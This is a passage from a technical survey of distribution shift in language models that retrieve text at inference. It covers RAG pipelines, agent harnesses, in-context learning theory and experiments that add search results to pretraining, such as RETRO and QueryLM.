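# Distribution shift between training and live use in language models that retrieve at inference

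## What a model retrieves at inference and how it can differ from training

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token comes next, and in most products the weights then stay fixed. The model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights without looking anything up, and it does not extend beyond the training data. Many systems therefore fetch text during inference, when the finished model answers users. They place search results, company documents or web pages next to the user's question in the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time. The fetched text is called retrieved context.

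Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A model that retrieves at inference may have learned to read one kind of text, or to operate one kind of search tool, and then encounter a different kind in live use.

### From a question to an answer

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of asking a model which team Messi plays for. A model whose training data stopped before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami, and it will probably give that outdated answer if it retrieves nothing.

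In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question from documents that a retriever selects by keywords or by learned similarity. Before any query arrives, software cuts the document collection into chunks, often of about a hundred words, and indexes them. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the common design, in which one neural encoder turns every chunk into a vector (a list of numbers) ahead of time and a second encoder does the same to the incoming query. The dot product of the two vectors is the relevance score, and the retriever returns the few chunks that score highest. An older method, BM25, scores chunks by the words they share with the query. The system then puts the selected chunks into the context window with the question, and the model writes an answer. For example, if one chunk is a recent match report that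 lists Messi in Inter Miami's line-up, the model can use it to answer a question about which club he plays for.

In that pipeline the model does not control what the retriever looks up. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. It searches through tool calls, which are pieces of output in an agreed format, such as the name of a search function followed by a query. Ordinary software intercepts and runs these calls. That software is part of the harness, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question), tool definitions, action format and control loop through which a model acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

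The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is typical. The harness sets up the system prompt and tools, assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the output is a final answer, the loop ends. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, collects the result, checks whether the accumulated text is too long, and repeats the loop. On the Messi question, an agent might search for his current club, get ten snippets dated from 2021 to 2025, search again with the year added, and then answer. The definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also covers the rules for what enters and leaves the context window, so trimming old search results earlier changes the harness, even if every tool keeps its name.

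The search environment consists of the document collection, the search engine and the format of its results. The live environment is the search environment and tools available to the model in actual use.

### Where a model can learn to use retrieved text

Developers train a language model in stages, and practice with retrieved text can come in at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), who experiment with adding search at this stage in *Search From the Start*, note that the text is still mostly static and that search is usually added later. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate worked examples, which can include retrieved passages and good answers drawn from them. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts questions, runs real or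 simulated searches along the way, and receives a reward when the final answer is right. Training then makes the behaviour that earned the reward more likely. Most search agents learn their skill at this stage, usually under a single harness, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CHART*.

The remaining possibility is context stuffing, which means placing retrieved text in the input of a model that was never trained to use such text. The best-known early test of this method went surprisingly well.

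That test is In-Context RALM, short for retrieval-augmented language modelling, by Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. Earlier systems had altered the network's architecture and retrained it to take in documents. Ram and colleagues left the weights alone and put the documents in front of the text. An ordinary language model gives the next token $x_i$ the probability $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<i}$ for everything written so far. In-Context RALM uses

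$$p_\theta(x_i \mid [R(x_{<i});\, x_{<i}])$$

where $R(x_{<i})$ is the document that the retriever returns for the text so far and the square brackets join two strings end to end. The $\theta$ is the same in both. For plain text prediction they repeated the search every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query, and a model of 6.7 billion parameters with retrieval matched one of 66 billion without it.

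They also tested question answering, scored by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer once differences such as capitalisation and punctuation are removed. Adding two retrieved Wikipedia passages before each question raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 12.0% to 31.0% on Natural Questions and from 54.8% to 60.1% on TriviaQA, two standard sets of factual questions. Two passages, sometimes one, gave most of the gain. The model was, in their words, "not pretrained, fine-tuned or prompted to be retrieval-augmented".

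So a model without retrieval training can still benefit a lot from retrieved text. But the test was easy in some ways. The passages were about a hundred words each and came from Wikipedia, which was already in LLaMA's training data, so the prose was familiar and only the arrangement, with passages followed by a question about them, might have been new. The experiment also compared retrieval only with no retrieval, so it did not measure how much higher the same model would have scored after training on retrieved passages.

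### How live text can differ

Yang and colleagues write distribution shift as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$ and classify cases by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the right answer, stays the same. This happens when a model is trained on encyclopaedia passages and then used on nurses' shift notes. The notes are terse and full of abbreviations, but the right answer to a question about any given note hasn't changed. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a different right answer. The bare Messi question is an example, because its answer changed in 2023.

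Retrieval can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. Once a current match report is in the context, the input is the question plus the report, and the right answer to that pair has not changed. The model has to read an unfamiliar passage instead of recalling an outdated fact. This is much of the reason for retrieving, and Yang and colleagues accordingly list RAG among the methods for adapting a model to new domains. Retrieval helps in this way only if the passage is current and the model follows it. Some concept shift can also remain after retrieval. Suppose every passage in training was accurate, so that repeating the passage was always correct, but the live web contains pages that are wrong. The same question with the same passage can then call for a different answer.

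Several things can differ in live use, often at the same time:

- The subject and style of the documents. A model used to encyclopaedia articles may get contracts, source code or chat logs. The retriever can stumble here too: Shah and colleagues count weak generalisation to new domains among the standing problems of learned retrievers.
- The share of irrelevant text. A distractor is a retrieved passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer. Live retrieval returns plenty of unhelpful text. When Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, had their systems fetch five stored entries from past conversations for each question, only 11% to 29% of the entries were relevant, depending on the set-up. Training on one clean passage per question is poor preparation for that.
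- Length and format. Ram and colleagues used short, uniform passages. A web page can run to thousands of words with menus and tables in it, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that flattening a table into plain text breaks the links between its rows and columns.
- Date. Facts change, and so does the language people use to ask about them. Shah and colleagues describe a slow decay in the match between queries and documents that sets off no alarm.
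- Agreement with stored knowledge. A retrieved passage may contradict what the model would have said unaided. Artificial test sets are full of such conflicts. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), which paired real fact-checked claims with evidence retrieved for them, found that they are rare in retrieved text, so results from artificial conflicts may say little about everyday use.
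- The tool interface. The names of the tools, the arguments they accept, the wording of the system prompt and the layout of the results can all change, and in deployed products, Zhang and colleagues observe, they change constantly.

### Two ways to get a wrong answer

When a retrieving model gets a question wrong, either the answer never reached the context, or it was there and the model misused it.

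The first failure has several possible causes. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), drawing on case studies, distinguishes documents that lack the answer, documents that contain it but rank too low, and documents that the retriever finds but the system drops while assembling the context. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, followed 500 questions through one pipeline and found that some answers were lost before any search ran. Cutting the documents into 80-token chunks and discarding the short leftovers removed the answers to 23 questions, compared with 3 for 140-token chunks.

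Muthyam's pipeline also shows that reducing one of the two failures can worsen the other. Raising the number of retrieved chunks from two to five increased the share of questions for which the right source was retrieved from 0.726 to 0.834. EM rose from 0.455 at two chunks to 0.481 at three, then fell to 0.367 at five. The five-chunk inputs averaged 470 tokens, close to the answering model's limit of 512, so truncation may account for part of the fall. That model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old, so these results don't predict how a current system would perform.

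Yuan and colleagues found that retrieval failures were more common than failures to use relevant text. With GPT-5-mini as the answering model, the first occurred on 11% to 46% of all questions and the second on 4% to 8%. The retrieval figure includes cases where the stored notes had never held enough detail. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports that a question-answering system for retail data scored 0.97 to 0.99 when given the correct evidence, which leaves almost no room for errors in using that evidence.

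Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reached the opposite conclusion for small models. When given a passage containing the answer, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.6% exact match (EM) on questions it could not answer alone. Adding such passages to questions it had answered correctly alone cut EM from 100% to 58.4%. Part of this is due to the metric, since EM marks correct but wordy answers wrong, and a looser count raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The model also ran at reduced, 4-bit precision. Pandey counted a passage as containing the answer if it included the answer's wording, even if it did not support the answer. The 100% baseline was guaranteed because Pandey selected questions the model had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Even after allowing for all this, a large gap remains between this model and GPT-5-mini.

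Both failures can be large in one system. In a test on combustion science, *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) reports that the retriever missed the source passage for 56.3% of questions. When it did find the passage, accuracy was still 17 points below the upper bound, which the paper attributes to the other passages retrieved with it. Together, these results most likely mean that a capable recent model mostly uses clean evidence well, so retrieval is the bottleneck, but that misuse returns with small models and noisy contexts.

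Van Duijn and colleagues recommend scoring the retriever and the answering model separately as well as jointly. This is particularly useful for studying distribution shift because missing evidence can have different causes in different systems. In a plain RAG pipeline, the language model does not choose the passages, so if they lack the answer, the cause may be gaps in the retriever's training but not in the language model's. In a search agent, the model writes the queries, so poor preparation for the live search engine can also cause missing evidence. A researcher who examines only how the model reads will overlook this problem.

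### Raw drop and mismatch cost

Suppose a developer trains a search agent on a fixed archive of web pages. The agent scores 60 when tested on the archive and 50 when tested on the live web (all scores here are invented). The developer then trains the same starting model by the same method on the live web, and it scores 53 there.

| Where the model trained | Score on the archive | Score on the live web |
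|---|---|---|
| Archive | 60 | 50 |
| Live web | not needed | 53 |

The raw drop is a model's score in its training environment minus its score in the live environment, here 60 − 50 = 10 points. The mismatch effect is how much higher the model would score in the live environment if it had been trained there, here 53 − 50 = 3 points. Mismatch doesn't explain the other 7 points, because a model trained in the live environment still scores 7 points below 60. The live web may simply be harder, with more junk in the results.

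Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, gave the same two quantities the names source drop and target drop. With S for the source domain, T for the target, and the first letter marking where the model trained,

$$\underbrace{SS - ST}_{\text{raw drop}} = \underbrace{TT - ST}_{\text{mismatch cost}} + \underbrace{SS - TT}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

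or 10 = 3 + 7. They measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across 21 models and found that a large source drop often reflected a move to a harder domain. Those models predate 2025 and the tasks were not retrieval tasks, so the sizes may not carry over, but the arithmetic does. It also works in the other direction. In an example of theirs, a model scores 70 at home and 85 in a new domain where a model trained on that domain would score 90. Nobody would notice a problem, and the mismatch still costs 5 points.

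Most studies report only the raw drop, largely for practical reasons. Measuring the raw drop takes one trained model and two tests. Measuring the mismatch cost requires a second training run in the live environment, and, as Calderon and colleagues note, training data from the target domain may not exist. For a search agent, that second run would also mean sending many queries to a live search engine whose results change from week to week. Outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial model, and often they cannot compute a proper raw drop either, because they do not know what search environment the developer trained it in.

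With context stuffing, the raw drop is undefined because the model was never trained with retrieval. The mismatch cost can still be measured by training the same model on text retrieved in the live environment and checking how much better it does than the frozen one. The rise from 12.0 to 31.0 in In-Context RALM is neither quantity, since it compares retrieval with no retrieval. The measured mismatch cost also depends on the quality of the second training run. If the live data were scarcer or noisier than the archive, the 53 in the example would be too low, and the true mismatch cost would be more than 3.

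## What theory predicts when retrieved material is unfamiliar

A model with fixed weights can still pick up a pattern from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given several pairs of inputs and outputs followed by a new input, it will often produce the matching output, even if that pattern never came up in training. Training fixes the procedure that the model applies to the data in its prompt, including any retrieved text. If that procedure works only for data like the training data, unfamiliar text can make it fail even when the text contains everything needed for the right answer.

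Nobody can yet write this procedure down for real text. For straight-line relationships between numbers it takes one line of algebra.

### The linear case

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Their model has one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the prompt, and omits that layer's usual nonlinear step. Each training prompt held $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x$. The answers were given by $y = w^\top x$, where $w$ was a hidden vector drawn afresh for every prompt. The inputs came from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which describes how widely inputs spread in each direction and was the same in every training prompt.

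They proved that gradient training, from suitable starting weights, reaches the best weights this layer can have, and they worked out what the trained layer computes. For a live prompt with $M$ examples it predicts

$$\hat y = x^\top \Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} x_i x_i^\top\Big) w, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances. The large bracket is the spread of the inputs in the live prompt. $\Gamma$ comes from training and sits in the weights. With long prompts in training and in use, $\Gamma$ approaches $\Lambda$ and the bracket approaches $\Lambda'$, the covariance of the live inputs, so that

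$$\hat y \to x^\top \Lambda^{-1} \Lambda' w.$$

If the two covariances are equal, they cancel and the prediction is correct. Otherwise, the prediction is wrong by a factor that depends on how the covariances differ.

In a one-dimensional example, the inputs have variance 1 in training and 4 in use, and the hidden rule is $y = 3x$. A live prompt might contain the pairs (2, 6) and (−2, −6). The trained layer averages the products $x_i y_i$, which gives 12, and divides by the training variance of 1. The resulting slope of 12 is four times too large, and more examples of the same kind will not correct it. Ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line, gets the right slope of 3 from the same prompt because it divides 12 by the prompt's average $x_i^2$, which is 4. The trained layer uses a constant where least squares computes this average from the data. Training did not penalise the constant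 because the input variance was always 1.

With enough examples in the prompt, the prediction stays accurate under many other changes. The live prompt can use a $w$ of any size and direction, its answers can be noisy, and the query can come from a different distribution than the examples. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore a poor predictor of error in this model, which loses accuracy when something changes that never varied during training.

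The length of the training prompts also affects the layer's answers. In one dimension with variance 1, $\Gamma$ equals $1 + 2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt. A layer trained on prompts of 20 examples therefore gives answers about 9% too small, no matter how many examples the live prompt contains.

### Which models and training mixtures escape

Varying the covariance during training isn't enough to fix this for a single linear layer. Zhang and colleagues drew a new covariance for each training prompt, but the layer can store only one matrix, so it learned a compromise. When the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the layer multiplies by one third instead of dividing by the current prompt's variance, so it is correct only when that variance is 3.

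Larger networks do better than the linear layer. The same researchers trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, which has many nonlinear layers, on problems with 20 input dimensions. Models trained on one fixed covariance coped with random covariances of ordinary size but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on random covariances improved results at the larger scales, but the models still did worse than least squares at nine times. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) reports a somewhat milder failure. Its transformer handled inputs scaled up by a factor of two "to some extent", but not much larger shifts. Doubling the inputs quadruples their variance, as in the worked example, so the fourfold error found there applies to the linear layer and shouldn't be expected of transformers in general.

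*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also supports varied training. Drawing each training sequence's input variances at random between 0 and 2 made its transformer better at handling shifted inputs. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), it is still unclear why large nonlinear models can handle shifts that the linear layer cannot.

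The GPT-2 models' error still jumped when a live prompt held more examples than any training prompt, whichever covariances the models had trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the vectors that mark each position in the prompt, since training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the end of the longest training prompt.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the training rules must be for a model to handle a change in the rule $w$ when the input distribution stays the same. They drew the training rules from a cap on a sphere in ten dimensions and gradually widened the cap. Models trained on caps reaching less than about 120° from the centre did well inside the cap and badly outside it. Above about 120°, they did well everywhere, including on rules pointing the opposite way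 from the centre of the cap. With noisy answers, the threshold rose to about 135°. The linear layer tolerated new rules because its training rules had pointed in every direction.

The narrowly trained models did beat least squares on familiar rules when the prompt held only a few examples, because they had in effect learned which rules to expect. A developer who trains on one narrow kind of document may see a similar gain on documents of that kind, which would make the later loss on unfamiliar ones harder to anticipate.

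### Retrieval as a noisy or shifted sample

A separate line of theory bounds the error that retrieval can cause. An early example, *C-RAG* (2024), aimed to certify the generation risks of retrieval-augmented language models. Later work relates these bounds to particular kinds of mismatch between the retrieved material and live use.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, allow the correct answer rule itself to differ between the document collection and live use. Their task is to choose between two labels. The model sees $n$ labelled examples and takes a majority vote. Either the examples are random draws from the live distribution $Q$, or a retriever picks the $n$ nearest to the query from a large corpus with distribution $P$. Three numbers describe how far $P$ is from $Q$:

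- $\lambda$ limits covariate shift: for any kind of live query, its frequency in the corpus is within a factor $\lambda$ of its live frequency.
- $\kappa$ is the minimum strength of the corpus's preference for the correct label, relative to the preference in live data.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of live queries on which the corpus misses that minimum or favours the wrong label.

Write $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ for the error rates of a classifier $f$ on the two distributions, and add a star for the lowest achievable rate. Then

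$$R_Q(f) - R_Q^* \le \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\big(R_P(f) - R_P^*\big).$$

Suppose the corpus is unreliable for 5% of live queries ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), $\lambda$ is 2 and $\kappa$ is 0.5. A classifier within 2 points of the best possible on the corpus is then within 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 points of the best possible in live use. Better learning can shrink only the second term. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any method that uses only the corpus, some case consistent with these values of $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ leaves an avoidable error of at least $\varepsilon/2$.

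In return, retrieval makes better use of each example. All $n$ retrieved examples lie close to the query and can vote, whereas most random ones are too far away to be informative. If the corpus is large enough, the retrieval bound is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{C\lambda^2}{\kappa^{\beta+1}}\, n^{-\frac{\beta+1}{2}}, \quad \text{against} \quad C'\, n^{-\frac{\beta+1}{2}\cdot\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+1}}$$

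for random live examples. Here $C$ and $C'$ are constants, $\alpha$ is larger when the right label changes gradually between neighbouring inputs, and $\beta$ is larger when few inputs are close calls. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, quadrupling $n$ cuts the shrinking part of the retrieval bound to a quarter and the other bound only to a half. Retrieval is therefore attractive with few examples and a well-matched corpus, and random live examples win eventually if the corpus is wrong about anything.

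The experimental results match the theory. On synthetic data with 16 examples, retrieval stayed ahead until the corpus gave reversed labels for about 40% of queries. With more examples, it fell behind at a much lower percentage. Zhu and colleagues then used sentences whose sentiment many people had rated, with about 40% disagreement, and asked Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to predict one person's ratings at a time. Retrieving from that person's own past ratings beat random selection by a wide margin. As other people's ratings filled the corpus, the advantage shrank and then reversed. The larger Qwen3.5-27B showed the same bias.

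Covariate shift alone only enlarges a constant in the bound of Zhu and colleagues, although it broke the linear layer that Zhang and colleagues studied. The results are compatible because they concern different shifts. Zhu and colleagues compare the corpus with live queries and assume a voting procedure that works on any inputs. Zhang and colleagues compare training prompts with live prompts, and their layer learned a procedure unsuited to the new inputs. Only the second comparison concerns what the model learned, so the bound of Zhu and colleagues could be tight for a system that loses no performance from the mismatch between training and live use.

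Developers can also put retrieved data into training. Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, analyse a model that has $m$ examples of its target task and adds $n$ more from whichever dataset a retriever picks. With probability $\delta$ the retriever picks a dataset with a different rule. They assume linear data in $d$ dimensions with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and that fine-tuning ends at the least-squares fit to the pooled examples. The expected squared error is then at least

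$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2\frac{d}{m+n-d-1} + \delta\Big(\frac{n}{m+n}\Big)^2 \Delta_{\min}^2$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the distance from the target rule to the nearest wrong one. They also give an upper bound of the same shape with unspecified constants. The middle term falls as the pool grows, and the last is the price of wrong retrieval. With $d = 20$, $m = 50$, $n = 150$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\Delta_{\min}^2 = 4$, training on the target examples alone adds 0.69 to the unavoidable noise. Pooling adds at least $0.11 + 2.25\,\delta$, so it is certain to be worse once the retriever is wrong more than about 26% of the time.

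Their second result assumes that passage quality falls with rank. Lower-ranked passages lie further from the query and have noisier labels, with the variance of both the distance and the noise proportional to $i^q$ at rank $i$, for some $q > 0$. The variance of the least-squares fit still shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. But a linear attention layer that weights all passages equally has a squared bias that grows as $n^{2q}$, even if every passage comes from the right task. With $q = 1$, doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the squared bias. The cause resembles that of the fourfold error in the worked example, since the layer does not correct for the spread of its inputs. In simulations, weighting passages by reliability removed the problem.

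This warning about long retrieved contexts is limited because Lad and Hao prove the divergence for an untrained layer and leave open whether training would teach the layer to reweight. They also assume that fine-tuning produces the least-squares outcome, without deriving it from training.

### A richer harness can lower the score

A search agent acts as well as reads, and its developer may revise the harness after training. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, give an exact accounting for that case. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its next action in each situation. Its return is the reward it collects, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, minus a penalty of strength $\tau$ for departing from a fixed reference model. For a given model in a given harness, the return $J$ is

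$$J = C - M.$$

The ceiling $C$ is the best return that any policy can reach under the harness. The mismatch $M$ is what this policy loses through its own choices, and it works out as

$$M = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\;\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's action probabilities $\pi$ are from the optimal ones $\pi^*$. The bar stands for an average over the situations the model actually encounters. The derivation requires a finite set of situations and actions, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every action nonzero probability.

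By definition, a score equals the best possible score minus a shortfall, the mismatch $M$. The formula for $M$ is useful because it makes the shortfall measurable from the model's choices. Training under a fixed harness changes only $M$, while a new harness can change both $M$ and the best possible score. With frozen weights, a new harness helps only if it raises the best possible score by more than it raises $M$.

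Mu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, which we can think of as two search tools. Under the old harness, the first tool yields a reward of 1 and the second 0. Under the new one, the first yields 0 and the second 2. With $\tau = 0.5$, the old optimal policy picks the first tool 88% of the time. If it is moved to the new harness unchanged, its return falls by 0.64, even though the optimal value rises by 0.95. Retraining to the new optimum would recover the loss and add the full 0.95. The unchanged policy would benefit only if the second tool yielded more than about 7.4.

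$M$ measures a model's distance from a perfect policy. Even a model trained in the live harness has a nonzero $M$, so the mismatch cost is the difference between its $M$ and that of the model trained outside the harness, not $M$ itself.

Mu and colleagues ran their main experiments on three families of small web-page tasks, such as ticking the right checkboxes, for which the optimal policy can be computed exactly. They trained Qwen3.5-2B under a basic harness, then reversed the order of the fields in its input. The contents, the available actions and the best achievable performance stayed the same, but the model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. When they instead presented the menu of actions as a list, the success rate was 86.0%.

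A second test added batched clicks, which carry out two clicks in one decision. The ceiling rose by 0.012 and the frozen model's mismatch by 0.123, so success dropped to 72.9%. Success reached 88.2% after further training under the new harness, compared with 83.4% after the same amount of training under the old one. A model trained under the new harness from the start had a mismatch of about 0.024 there, compared with 0.137 for the frozen model, so the mismatch reduced the frozen model's return by roughly 0.113.

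Mu and colleagues made six harnesses, and the frozen model did worse after 22 of the 30 possible switches from one to another. In 13 of those 22, no amount of training could have beaten the original return. Of the other nine, seven raised the ceiling on return, and further training brought all seven above the original. The two that lowered the ceiling gained nothing. The size of the initial loss did not predict the eventual gain well. A higher ceiling also does not always mean more finished tasks. In one of the seven, return rose while the success rate fell by half a point, because return includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

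For coding agents, nobody can compute the optimum, so the experiments used a stronger model in its place. Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling ranked five harnesses in order of measured accuracy, which neither estimate did alone. The estimates came from three tasks, and one was negative even though it estimated a success probability, so they are usable for ranking at most. The same decomposition applies to search agents, but the sizes of its terms may differ because none of the experiments involved a search engine.

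### Whether context can replace learning in the weights

Researchers informally dispute how much a model can learn from its context if training fixes the procedure it uses. Sceptics distinguish information, such as a user's favourite colour retrieved from a database, from knowledge. By knowledge they mean new ways of understanding a subject, which a person develops over years by building on earlier learning. If a model with frozen weights were given a textbook on a science unlike anything in its training data, they expect that it could not understand, criticise and extend the field. They grant that in-context learning may imitate a few weight updates, but argue that fixed weights cannot reproduce what millions of updates would have built.

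One reply to the sceptics rests on the conjecture that gradient descent and in-context learning both approximate Bayesian learning. If they do, the context might work well up to some capacity limit, and developers could then train what the model had worked out into its weights. The sceptics answer that Bayesian inference cannot find a hypothesis outside its hypothesis space, however long the context. Another reply is that the sceptics use the wrong standard, because a system that keeps recording new facts, retrieving them and acting on them is still learning, whatever the mechanism. Its database could eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that have not yet been written.

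The linear case partly supports both sides. Its frozen layer learned new slopes from the prompt alone, but it never divided by the right variance, however many examples it was given. Neither side offers a measurement. The sceptical argument matters little for most retrieval, because a question such as which club a footballer currently plays for requires only one new fact and a familiar way of reading. It matters more for documents in a field whose concepts the model lacks.

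### What the models leave out

The linear prompts pair questions with their answers, whereas a model given a retrieved passage has to find the relevant sentence in prose and relate it to the question. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to this setting in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using a predictor that adds a term for the query to a term for the retrieved documents. They prove that one linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on this predictor. When they added nonlinear layers and used real data, the correspondence held well for bicycle-hire records but less well for California house prices, which have more extreme values. They do not claim that it literally describes what language models compute.

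The theory also leaves out stored knowledge. The linear layer starts each prompt with no information about $w$ except that its average is zero, so nothing in the prompt can contradict what it learned. No one knows what corresponds to $\Lambda$ in a model trained on a large share of the web, so no one can calculate how far a nurse's shift notes lie outside it. The retrieval bounds assume a single retrieval step, but an agent's first query affects everything it reads afterwards.

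The harness result accounts for many steps, but developers cannot use it to predict which revision will hurt performance. Reversing the fields and turning the menu into a list both left the optimal policy unchanged. Mu and colleagues learned by running the model that only reversing the fields severely hurt performance.

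## Experiments that add search to pretraining

The most direct test of whether a model has to learn to use retrieved text is to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their training data included search results, then let both search. The gap between their scores measures how much performance a model loses when it is pretrained without search but uses it later. Pretraining is expensive, so these experiments use small models.

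### From REALM to related documents

REALM (2020) was one of the first systems to include retrieval in pretraining. It learned to fill in missing words using retrieved documents while also training its retriever. Because the retriever kept changing, REALM had to re-encode the whole document collection every few hundred steps, which is impractical for a trillion tokens. RETRO (2022) froze the retriever instead. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens, retrieves the nearest neighbours of each chunk, and passes them through a separate encoder to the network that generates the next chunk.

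Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, rebuilt RETRO at sizes up to 9.5 billion parameters and trained ordinary GPT models on the same text for the same number of steps. Retrieval added about 25% to the computing time. After fine-tuning with retrieved passages, their best RETRO variant scored 54.1% exact match on Natural Questions, and their best GPT model scored 50.9%. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of adding retrieval only after pretraining, because GPT received only the top passage while the RETRO variant also received lower-ranked ones.

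Wang and colleagues also tested retrieval on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short text. When they put the top retrieved chunk in front of each item, the accuracy of the 9.5-billion-parameter GPT model fell from 72.3% to 24.1%, roughly the score of random guessing. RETRO scored 70.6% with retrieval. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT gave too much attention to noisy text. In-Context RALM had gained from retrieval with frozen weights, but its passages answered factual questions, and a retriever probably finds much less that helps with commonsense questions.

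*In-Context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) changed only the order of the training documents. Developers usually fill each context window with unrelated documents, so a model gets no practice in using one document to predict the next. Shi and colleagues placed related documents side by side, using each only once. On TriviaQA, adding retrieved passages lowered the conventional model's score from 49.3% to 48.1% but raised the new model's from 48.0% to 51.6%. On Natural Questions, both models scored 17.0% without retrieval; with it, the conventional model scored 28.5% and the new model 32.2%. Neither had seen a search query in training, so the new model's advantage of about 3.6 points with retrieval came from practice in reading across documents.

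Two later systems trained models to look up facts during pretraining. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, inserted database lookups into Wikipedia text, each consisting of an entity and a relation, such as Napoleon and his birth date. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written lookup with a vector taken from the model's internal state. Both papers mostly compare their models with ordinary models that don't look anything up, which does not measure how much a mismatch between training and live use hurts performance. Zhao and colleagues also report one test against plain RAG on a GPT-2 model of the same size. RAG did better at completing factual statements (75.8% against 58.7%) but worse on the factual accuracy of short biographies (20.1% against 23.9%).

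### How QueryLM learned to search

Ponkshe and colleagues made the fullest comparison so far. Their model, QueryLM, writes search queries in plain words and reads web text in return. To teach it this, they wrote searches into ordinary documents:

1. A large model, GLM-5.2, read about 10,000 Wikipedia articles and marked places where a search could help predict an upcoming fact. It then wrote each query from the preceding text alone, which reduced the risk of putting the answer in the query.
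2. They fine-tuned a smaller model on these examples and ran it over the whole training corpus. It estimated, after every token, the probability that a search should start there. They kept positions with a probability of at least 5%.
3. To simulate a web search cheaply, they ran each query through BM25 on a local copy of 134 million web documents. From the top ten passages they kept the sentences that shared the most words with the query.
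4. They dropped any search whose results had too few words in common with what the document said next.

For example, a passage on Dante might break off after "originally titled his masterwork", continue with a query and a few sentences from the web, and then resume with "La Commedia".

Training on this text uses the ordinary next-token objective with one change. If $\tilde x$ is the document with its searches inserted and $\mathcal{I}_R$ is the set of positions occupied by search results, the loss is

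$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin \mathcal{I}_R} \log p_\theta(\tilde x_t \mid \tilde x_{<t}).$$

The sum skips the result tokens, but they still appear in the context $\tilde x_{<t}$ of every later token. The model therefore learns when to search, what query to write and how to continue a text given the results, without learning to produce the results.

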